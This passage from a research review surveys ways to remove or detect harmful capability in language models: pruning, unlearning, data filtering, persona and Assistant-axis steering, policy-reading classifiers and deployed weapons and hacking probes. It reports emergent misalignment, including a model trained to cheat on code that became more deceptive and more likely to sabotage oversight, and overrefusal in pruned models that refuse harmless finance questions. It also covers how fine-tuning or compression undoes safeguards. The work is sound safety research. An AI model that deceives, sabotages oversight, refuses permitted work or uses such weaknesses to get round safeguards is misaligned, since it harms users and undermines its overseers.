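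Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for different harms in the same model formed mostly early in training. A model may therefore represent harms as distinct long before its ability to write about them can be separated from its other abilities.

Other models mostly fit the pattern. Under the stronger bypass, pruning achieved a 39.7% reduction in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, compared with 97.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pretrained Qwen models are a possible exception, because pruning worked well on them before any safety training, but they already refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests, perhaps because their pretraining data contained examples of refusals. Results also varied with size in the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers couldn't separate harm from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so imperfectly at 7 billion,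 and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

These percentages are the best results from many settings, measured on the same kind of data the researchers used for tuning, so they show what is possible more than what a developer should expect. The Olmo versions differ in both the amount and the kind of training. Preference optimisation is the most likely cause of the late jump, but confirming that would take a controlled training run.

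### What the pruned models lose

Pruning lowers scores only slightly on most standard tests. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

The damage is worse near the topics that models learn to refuse. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about finance, where models should refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one apologised first in 73.0% of cases and the larger one in 45.9%. Neither had apologised before pruning. A bank that pruned its assistant to stop it helping with fraud could find that it also refuses to discuss pensions.

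The claim that pruned models still understand harm also needs qualification. With refusal bypassed, the models still explained fairly well why a request was harmful, though their scores fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen2.5-14B. But when the researchers asked Llama whether harmless requests were harmful, the share of wrong answers rose from 2% to 32%. Without the bypass, both models refused at least 99% of requests for an explanation. A moderation team that wanted a model to discuss harm without producing it would have to fix these refusals first.

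A small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the pruned models' ability to produce harm, although a second model rated more of their answers useless than those of unpruned models. Even fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened the effect of pruning. Afterward, harmfulness in pruned Llama was 88% lower than in an unpruned copy with the same training, but in the largest Qwen model it was only 32% lower. The recovery is unsurprising because pruning left the knowledge in place. Orgad describes the pruning as a way of studying models and "not an unlearning method".

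### A different mechanism for emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as poor medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice suggested street racing when asked what to do about boredom. If all harmful output depended on one set of weights, pruning those weights should also prevent emergent misalignment.

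Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models that they had already pruned to reduce harmful answers, using bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. The earlier pruning sometimes reduced such answers, but by much less than pruning designed to reduce emergent misalignment.

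In the purpose-built version, they trained a model to give one kind of bad advice, found the weights behind its answers, and zeroed those weights in a fresh copy before fine-tuning it on bad advice. Emergent misalignment fell substantially. In most cases, zeroing the weights found with one kind of advice also helped when the fine-tuning used another, which fits other evidence that emergent misalignment involves shared directions in the activations. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice about as well as unpruned ones, so the pruning limited how far the behaviour spread.

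AI models seem to have at least two broad mechanisms for producing harm, one for complying with harmful requests and one for producing harm that nobody requested. Each is shared across categories of harm. A developer who removed the first would still need a separate safeguard against the second.

### Training a model away from harmful answers

Two methods from 2024 also act on the production of harm, but they retrain the model instead of zeroing weights. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduces Representation Rerouting, which trains a model to redirect the activations that lead to a harmful answer so that they produce a refusal or incoherent text. It worked against a range of attacks not used in its training. Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with related methods, produced about a hundredth as much harmful output under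 strong attack. However, the tests used new forms of attack but did not add new categories of harm. Orgad and colleagues note that later evaluations found defences of this kind less robust than they first appeared.

Safe Unlearning comes closer to a transfer test. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) trained models to make known harmful answers unlikely, then asked them harmful questions that the training hadn't included. Without the defence, one model gave harmful answers to 67–94% of these questions, depending on the form of attack. Safe Unlearning lowered the range to 0–26%. In a second model, the range fell from 25–91% to 0–15%.

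The paper uses perplexity to measure how unlikely the harmful answers became. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among ten. The first model's perplexity on answers to the new questions rose from 1.84 to about 763,000. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed evenly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is usually between 30,000 and 260,000 tokens. A perplexity this far above guessing suggests that the model learned to avoid such answers, which it could do without losing the knowledge behind them.

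Harmful answers share features such as an opening that agrees to help and, often, a list of steps, so avoidance learned on one question could easily carry over to another. This would explain the transfer even if the model lost no knowledge. *SafeLLM* (2025), a later method, had a similar effect on new questions. For questions about counterfeiting, the probability of the harmful content fell from 0.35 to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. In the SafeLLM paper's tests, the method also let through fewer harmful answers than Safe Unlearning. For both methods, the new questions may belong to categories covered in training, so the pruning experiments are still the clearer evidence of transfer between harms.

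### Removing knowledge of one hazard

Unlearning research usually starts from a specific hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the test that most of this work uses. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons, but not instructions for making them. After unlearning, a model should do no better on them than guessing (25%, since each question has four options), and should keep its score on MMLU, a general test of 57 school and professional subjects.

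Their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model with two goals. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction $u$. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to what they were:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{hazardous}}\|h(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{ordinary}}\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the model being trained, $h_0$ is the activation in the original model, $c$ sets how large the scrambled activations should be, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. The later layers then receive noise whenever the text is about the hazard.

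RMU and circuit breakers work in much the same way, since both divert activations on chosen text. The main difference is that RMU uses documents about one hazardous subject, while circuit breakers use harmful answers of many kinds. The choice of training data therefore strongly influences whether the result is specific or general. It also affects how well the method guards against harmful requests. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* compared the methods on such requests and found that models trained with RMU generally gave harmful answers more often than those trained with circuit breakers or Safe Unlearning.

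Later methods can lower WMDP scores with little measured loss of general ability. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations without changing its weights. This cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.05%.

An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide large losses in a few of them. If every subject counts equally, a drop of 0.85 points could come from losing 24 points in each of two subjects, such as computer security and college computer science, with no change in the rest. A developer who removes one hazard should therefore check the scores for closely related subjects separately.

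Neighbouring knowledge is at risk because hazardous and ordinary biology share most of their concepts. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) builds a guardrail from sparse autoencoder features. One version uses features found by searching a public catalogue for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity". The biology list is full of features for cell processes, laboratory techniques and biotechnology in general, so a guardrail that reacts to them has little basis for distinguishing a student's question about cell division from one about a pathogen.

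### How long unlearning lasts

To find out whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only hidden it, researchers can retrain the model on part of the subject and test it on the rest. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) uses 1,020 biology questions for retraining and 255 others for testing. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 51% on those 255. If accuracy on them recovers quickly, unlearning probably only hid the knowledge, because the retraining didn't include those questions.

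Standard unlearning methods work poorly against attackers who can retrain the model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a common method, negative preference optimisation, was highly vulnerable to retraining that restored the model's ability to answer biology questions. The paper's own method prevented this recovery in the same test, so unlearning may not be inherently fragile. But the test covered only one hazard in one 7-billion-parameter model.

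Unlearning can also fail when nobody is trying to undo it. Engineers often compress a model by rounding its weights, and with 4 bits each weight can take only 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail under this compression. A likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the nearest available value to both is 0.5, rounding erases the change. The paper proposes a method that survives compression and tests it on all three WMDP subjects, though only with multiple-choice questions.

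A developer with several hazards to remove has to decide whether to treat them together. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) makes biology, cybersecurity and chemistry separate targets, each with its own data for finding the knowledge, removing it and checking the result. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines two of them in a single score:

$$\text{Forget Acc}=\sqrt{\frac{(\text{Bio Acc})^2+(\text{Cyber Acc})^2}{2}}$$

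A model that scored 25% on biology and 43% on cybersecurity would get a combined score of 35.2%, the same as a model that scored 35.2% on both. The first has apparently lost its biology knowledge and kept its hacking knowledge, while the second has kept some of each. A combined score is convenient for ranking methods, but it hides this difference, which a developer worried mainly about one category needs to know.

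Developers may also learn of new hazards one after another. *ICCU* (2026) is designed for this and uses refusal rules in the model's prompt instead of repeated retraining. This avoids the risk that each new round of training disturbs the last, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the model. To measure interference between hazards, researchers could remove each of the three WMDP subjects in turn and test all three every time, which would take only nine results.

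### Leaving the hazard out of the training data

A model can't easily recover what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and kept the models' knowledge of such threats about as low as safeguards added after training did.

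When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering worked more than ten times better than the safeguards added after training. This is the strongest evidence for any kind of removal when a company publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

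Filtering training data has to be specific, because developers must decide in advance which subjects to leave out. If they miss one, they can't filter it out later without retraining the model. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt, as tests of filtered models showed. Methods based on circuit breakers helped in those tests because they act on how the model uses knowledge, whatever its source.

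### Why one shared ability can sit on top of separate knowledge

A simple model shows how these results fit together. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Suppose that the harmfulness of a model's answers in category $c$ is

$$H_c = w \times s \times k_c$$

where $w$ is the model's willingness to answer, $s$ is its shared ability to write harmful answers, and $k_c$ is its knowledge of that hazard, each between 0 and 1. Refusal training lowers $w$, pruning lowers $s$, and unlearning lowers a single $k_c$. With refusal bypassed, $w$ is 1. Let $s$ start at 1, with knowledge of 0.8 for biology and 0.7 for hacking. Suppose that each removal cuts its target to 0.1, and that fine-tuning brings $s$ back to 0.9:

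| State of the model | Harmful biology answers | Harmful hacking answers | Biology knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Shared ability pruned | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Biology unlearned | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Pruned and biology unlearned | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Both, then fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Pruning reduces the ability to produce harm in every category at once because the categories share an ability, but fine-tuning can restore them all for the same reason. Unlearning biology doesn't reduce the ability to hack, but it remains effective if the shared ability returns. Retraining on biology would raise $k_c$ again, more easily after unlearning than after filtering. A developer could combine a general intervention for all harms with a specific one for the hazards where a single success would be worst.

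In real models, knowledge and the ability to write aren't independent, since removing facts in the trivia experiment also weakened the production of harmful content. But that experiment used ordinary facts, and Orgad said in the talk that the team hadn't looked closely at pruning facts about dangerous things, such as what a bomb is.

Under this model, a developer also has to match the test to what was removed. A multiple-choice question measures $k_c$ and hardly involves $s$, so a pruned model could do nearly as well on WMDP as before and still be much less able to write out a plan. An unlearned model could fail WMDP and still write hate speech as fluently as before, because hate speech takes very little specialist knowledge and unlearning has almost nothing to remove. A developer who wants less hate speech has to work on the language model's willingness or ability to produce it.

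## What covers harms that nobody listed?

A developer can only filter out or unlearn a hazard that someone has thought of. Pooled detectors, general steering vectors and pruning might also work on harms that nobody has thought of, which would be a strong reason to prefer them. Experiments usually test this by leaving a known category out of the training data, but success there is weak evidence about harms nobody has listed.

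A detector that catches a harm left out of its examples may still miss harms that nobody foresaw. Suppose a detector built without examples of self-harm catches it anyway. The company that made the underlying language model had self-harm on its own list and probably trained the model to refuse such requests, so the detector may be picking up the results of that training. The model has had no such training for an unforeseen harm. An unforeseen harm may also resemble the listed harms less than they resemble each other, since people tend to list the harms that are easiest to recognise, and a direction pooled from the listed harms would then cover it less well.

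### A harm missing from the lists

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a recent example of an unlisted harm. None of the twelve MLCommons hazards covers it, though the suicide and self-harm category comes close. OpenAI's standard safety tests had long included suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to these tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes new test sets for both.

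According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, an update raised the share of ChatGPT's replies that followed OpenAI's rules from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. Before the update, then, the model did much worse on psychosis, which was missing from the standard tests, than on suicide, a related harm that they included. The two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty, and OpenAI may have written some of the rules after it trained the older model. Still, the 50-point gap suggests that existing safety training covered psychosis poorly.

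Anyone reading those conversations could have seen that something was wrong, but some harms would escape even a careful reader. Engineers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and chemists realised only in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. If a chatbot had existed in 1950 and explained how to fill a refrigerator with them, nobody checking the answer would have objected.

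### Emergent misalignment as evidence for a shared signal

If a model's activations contained one signal for bad behaviour of any kind, a developer could monitor that signal without listing harms. The best evidence for such a signal comes from emergent misalignment, where bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

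Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching, so the implied intent seems to matter. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. A signal for broad misalignment may therefore reveal little about ordinary misuse, which fits the pruning evidence that the two depend on different weights.

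In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the signal using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad answers, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones.

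This feature also became more active in cases that the researchers' misalignment test missed. When they mixed good and bad training data, its activity rose at 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the test but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A feature found through one kind of bad behaviour had flagged another, though a person would still have had to work out what was wrong.

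No single feature accounted for every kind of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Other features, such as one for sarcasm, could cause those errors. Wang and colleagues also point out that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar persona features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

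*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. It found them by comparing the model's activations on identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the directions may encode more than broad misalignment.

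### Is it the same direction every time?

In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice develop nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and that a direction from one model can reduce misalignment in others. That would be very useful against unforeseen harms. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the format of the training data:

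| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

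Removing a misalignment direction taken from another model can even increase misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so this is another example of perpendicular directions interacting.

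Li and colleagues could also predict, before fine-tuning, which prompts would bring out the misalignment. Prompts whose activations were further from those of the training data drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 model-dataset combinations. If this holds generally, a signal learned from known misalignment will work best on new misalignment that resembles it.

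The measurements are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to differences in the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It took an honesty vector computed in the normal version of Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy fine-tuned on risky financial data. Although the vector was built without any examples of the resulting misalignment, it reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one steering method and to 20.8% with another.

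### The Assistant axis

The toxic persona feature represents one bad character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Anthropic, instead measured how far a model is from its usual character. The researchers recorded the activations of three models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average over roles from the average for its default behaviour. They called the resulting direction the Assistant axis, and building it doesn't require a list of harms.

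They then prevented activations from moving too far from the Assistant end. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation's position on the axis is 3, this "capping" adds 2 units. If the position is 6, capping changes nothing.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful role with a harmful question, drawn from 44 harm categories. Without capping, the models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of the prompts, depending on the model. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60% in the two models tested, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. That is broad coverage for one direction, though they chose the layers and threshold partly by how well those settings worked on these prompts.

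The method also reduced emotional dependence. In one simulated conversation, Qwen drifted away from the Assistant end as it promised a troubled user exclusive companionship and supported their withdrawal from other people. With capping, it still comforted the user but suggested contact with others. In another conversation, uncapped Qwen encouraged a user to believe they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, while the capped version responded more cautiously. These cases are the best evidence that a general safeguard can cover a harm missing from standard lists. But there were only a handful of conversations, all with simulated users, and the researchers knew which harms they were looking for.

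The axis measures distance from the model's usual role, not harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The villains in the studio's crime game would also be far from the Assistant, so capping would tend to pull them out of character.

### Harm that stays in character

Signals based on character could catch a model that turns malicious, deceptive or overly devoted to a user. They are much less likely to catch a helpful assistant giving an answer that nobody has recognised as dangerous. In the refrigerant example, the chatbot would answer in its normal voice, with no sign of a toxic persona. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and practical how-to requests kept models close to the Assistant end of the axis, so this request would probably score among the safest.

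Even with a familiar harm, a normal position on the axis doesn't guarantee a safe answer. After a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, a series of ordinary explanations brought its activations back to the Assistant range. Qwen then refused only half the time when asked about obtaining a fake passport.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Another approach is to make it quick to add a new harm to the list. An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy used to label them. A policy-reading classifier takes a written policy along with the content to check, and decides whether the content breaks the policy. To cover emotional dependence, a developer could write a paragraph prohibiting replies that present the chatbot as a replacement for friends, and start using it the same day. The crime-game studio could write a policy that allows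 talk of robbery but not slurs.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that reason about a policy, and recommends them for emerging harms and for harms with too few examples to train a classifier. It also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them, and that this reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of all computing.

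To save compute, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, then has a policy-reading model review it. This weakens protection against new harms, because a conversation about an unlisted subject may never reach the policy-reading model if the classifiers look only for listed ones.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often models applied several policies to the same text and got every one right. The rate was 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 52.2% for OpenAI's internal version, and 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking.

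Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, built a test that comes closer to unforeseen harms. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first contains about 16 separate rules, and the second adds exceptions and conditions. The third expresses similar rules through invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about harm. The table shows how often models identified exactly the right set of broken rules:

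| Classifier | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different rules were independent, it would need about 96% accuracy per rule to get all 16 right 54% of the time. With invented concepts, a policy has about 33 rules, and 94% accuracy per rule would produce its score of 12.9%. But high accuracy per rule is easier to reach because most rules in each policy aren't broken. Among the rules that GPT-5.5 flagged or should have flagged, it was wrong on about 10% with separate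 rules and 31% with invented concepts, so unfamiliar concepts do make the task much harder.

A developer who discovers one new harm usually needs one new rule, so accuracy per rule is the better guide. Checking rules separately also helps. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, with any related exceptions and conditions attached, its score on the second kind of policy rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Many of the remaining errors came from surface cues, as with the harm probes. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a prohibited claim that the chatbot had only quoted or rejected.

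Smaller classifiers can also read policies. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports 84.5% average accuracy on policy benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model, which ran about 11 times faster than a similar model that writes out its reasoning. But success on unseen rules from one benchmark may not carry over to another. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports leading results on rules its model hadn't seen in training. On SafePyramid, the 8-billion-parameter version of that model identified exactly which rules were broken in only 6.5% of the easiest cases, even when it checked one rule at a time. Similarly, *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to the training data raised a classifier's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on the benchmark that supplied the policies, but barely changed it on two others.

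Policy-reading classifiers shorten the time between discovering a harm and guarding against it, but they don't help discover it. For example, nobody could have written a policy against ozone-depleting refrigerants in 1950, because nobody yet knew that refrigerants damaged the ozone layer.

### Looking for anything unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to define harm. A detector learns what a model's activations normally look like and flags whatever differs. One standard score is the Mahalanobis distance,

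$$d(h)^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. Suppose activations have two numbers, with a mean of zero and variances of 9 and 1. An activation of (3, 0) gets a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary, while (0, 3) gets 9, because the second number rarely strays that far.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many anomaly scores on models trained to behave oddly in certain situations. Some detectors separated normal from odd cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the approach may be useful when little is at stake, but that it needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it for serious risks.

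False alarms are a bigger problem here than for an ordinary harm detector, because most unusual conversations are harmless. Suppose ten out of a million conversations involve a new harm, and a detector catches nine of them while flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so people would have to review thousands of conversations in rare languages or about obscure hobbies to find those nine.

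Comparing a model before and after training is more manageable because it involves only two models. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the misalignment questions, ranking features only by how much their activity changed on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. Someone reading through all 100 might have noticed these four without knowing what had gone wrong, but would have spent most of their time on the others. The researchers didn't establish whether the next step, finding which features cause bad behaviour, would work if they didn't know what behaviour to look for.

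An anomaly detector wouldn't have flagged the refrigerant request either, because a question about filling a refrigerator is ordinary. It might have flagged conversations that showed emotional dependence while they were rare, but a detector that kept updating its model of normal use would have stopped flagging them once they became common.

### Testing on harms that appeared later

The fairest test would use harms that came to light after the safeguard was finished. A developer could take a safeguard from the end of 2024, keep its list of harms and written policies unchanged, and test it on harms that people first reported in 2025 and 2026. The model inside the safeguard would also have to predate 2025, because a newer model's training data might include reports of those harms.

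Since unfamiliar wording can lower a score by itself, the developer could also test the safeguard on recent examples of old harms and compute

$$\text{gap}=R_{\text{old harms}}-R_{\text{new harms}}$$

where each $R$ is the share of harmful conversations caught, with both sets recorded after the freeze and at the same rate of false alarms. OpenAI's figures on suicide and psychosis are a rough, accidental version of this comparison for a model's replies. For a policy-reading classifier, the developer could run the test twice, first with the old policies and then with one written for the new harm. The first result would measure coverage of unlisted harms, and the second would show how well new text fixes the gap.

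Nobody seems to have published a test of whether safety interventions cover harms that nobody foresaw. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) partly does this for images by testing classifiers on policy definitions absent from their training, and by changing the policy while keeping the image the same. But those policies are the paper's own, so the test measures how well classifiers adapt to new text, not whether they cover unforeseen harms.

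A frozen test would probably contain few new harms. If a safeguard caught six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on new harms would run from about 26% to 88%, and collecting more conversations about each harm wouldn't narrow that range. Someone would also have to decide what counts as new, because moving an old harm to another category, as MLCommons did with non-sexual child abuse, shouldn't count. The test also can't include a harm until somebody notices it, which took more than forty years with the refrigerants.

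## Why do deployed safeguards concentrate on a few harms?

Leading developers train their models to refuse many kinds of harmful requests, but the dedicated detectors they describe publicly mostly guard against a few harms, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and hacking. Every extra detector adds false alarms, so a developer can't run a strict one for every harm on a long list. Companies have reserved strict detectors for harms where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

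### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's method for guarding its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the list permits help with college chemistry homework but forbids help making certain tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the list to generate synthetic training examples, then trains classifiers on them. Unlike a policy-reading classifier, these classifiers don't take the list as input, so Anthropic has to retrain them to change the rules.

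According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the cheaper two-stage successor works. The linear probe scores Claude's activations at every token while Claude writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier examines the request and the reply together, because a reply can look harmless on its own. The system then combines the two scores:

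$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The probe can escalate this often because each escalation leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The system adds about 1% to the computing required.

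Training the probe was harder than training an ordinary classifier. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score a reply before it is complete, and a harmful reply may start harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position $t$ by its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

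A passage that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe's penalty is therefore almost zero for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but large for a confident false alarm.

The fall in refusals between the two versions, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the benefit of the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third on a like-for-like basis. The evidence that the new system is more robust is also weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate they would have found between three and four, but the difference could be partly luck. The evidence that the new system uses less computing is much clearer.

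All these tests concern CBRN weapons. They show how well a narrow safeguard can work, but the same design may not work as well for fraud or hate speech.

### Google DeepMind's probes for hacking

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose this harm partly because it is hard to separate from useful work. A request to attack a website can closely resemble a request to test its defences, and both resemble ordinary programming. Security experts selected and labelled short attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them, such as questions about how a well-known data breach happened.

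The probes had to work on kinds of input missing from their training data, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. An ordinary linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, failed badly on these. Suppose a probe scores harmless tokens −1 and harmful ones 10. If 100 of a million tokens are harmful, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

The researchers' preferred probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. In simplified form, with $v_j$ as the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ as its learned weight, the prompt's score is

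$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

In the example, the highest window still scores 10, however long the prompt is. The table compares this probe with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token but still averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers simply asked to classify each request:

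| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Taking the highest score gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the preferred probe. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

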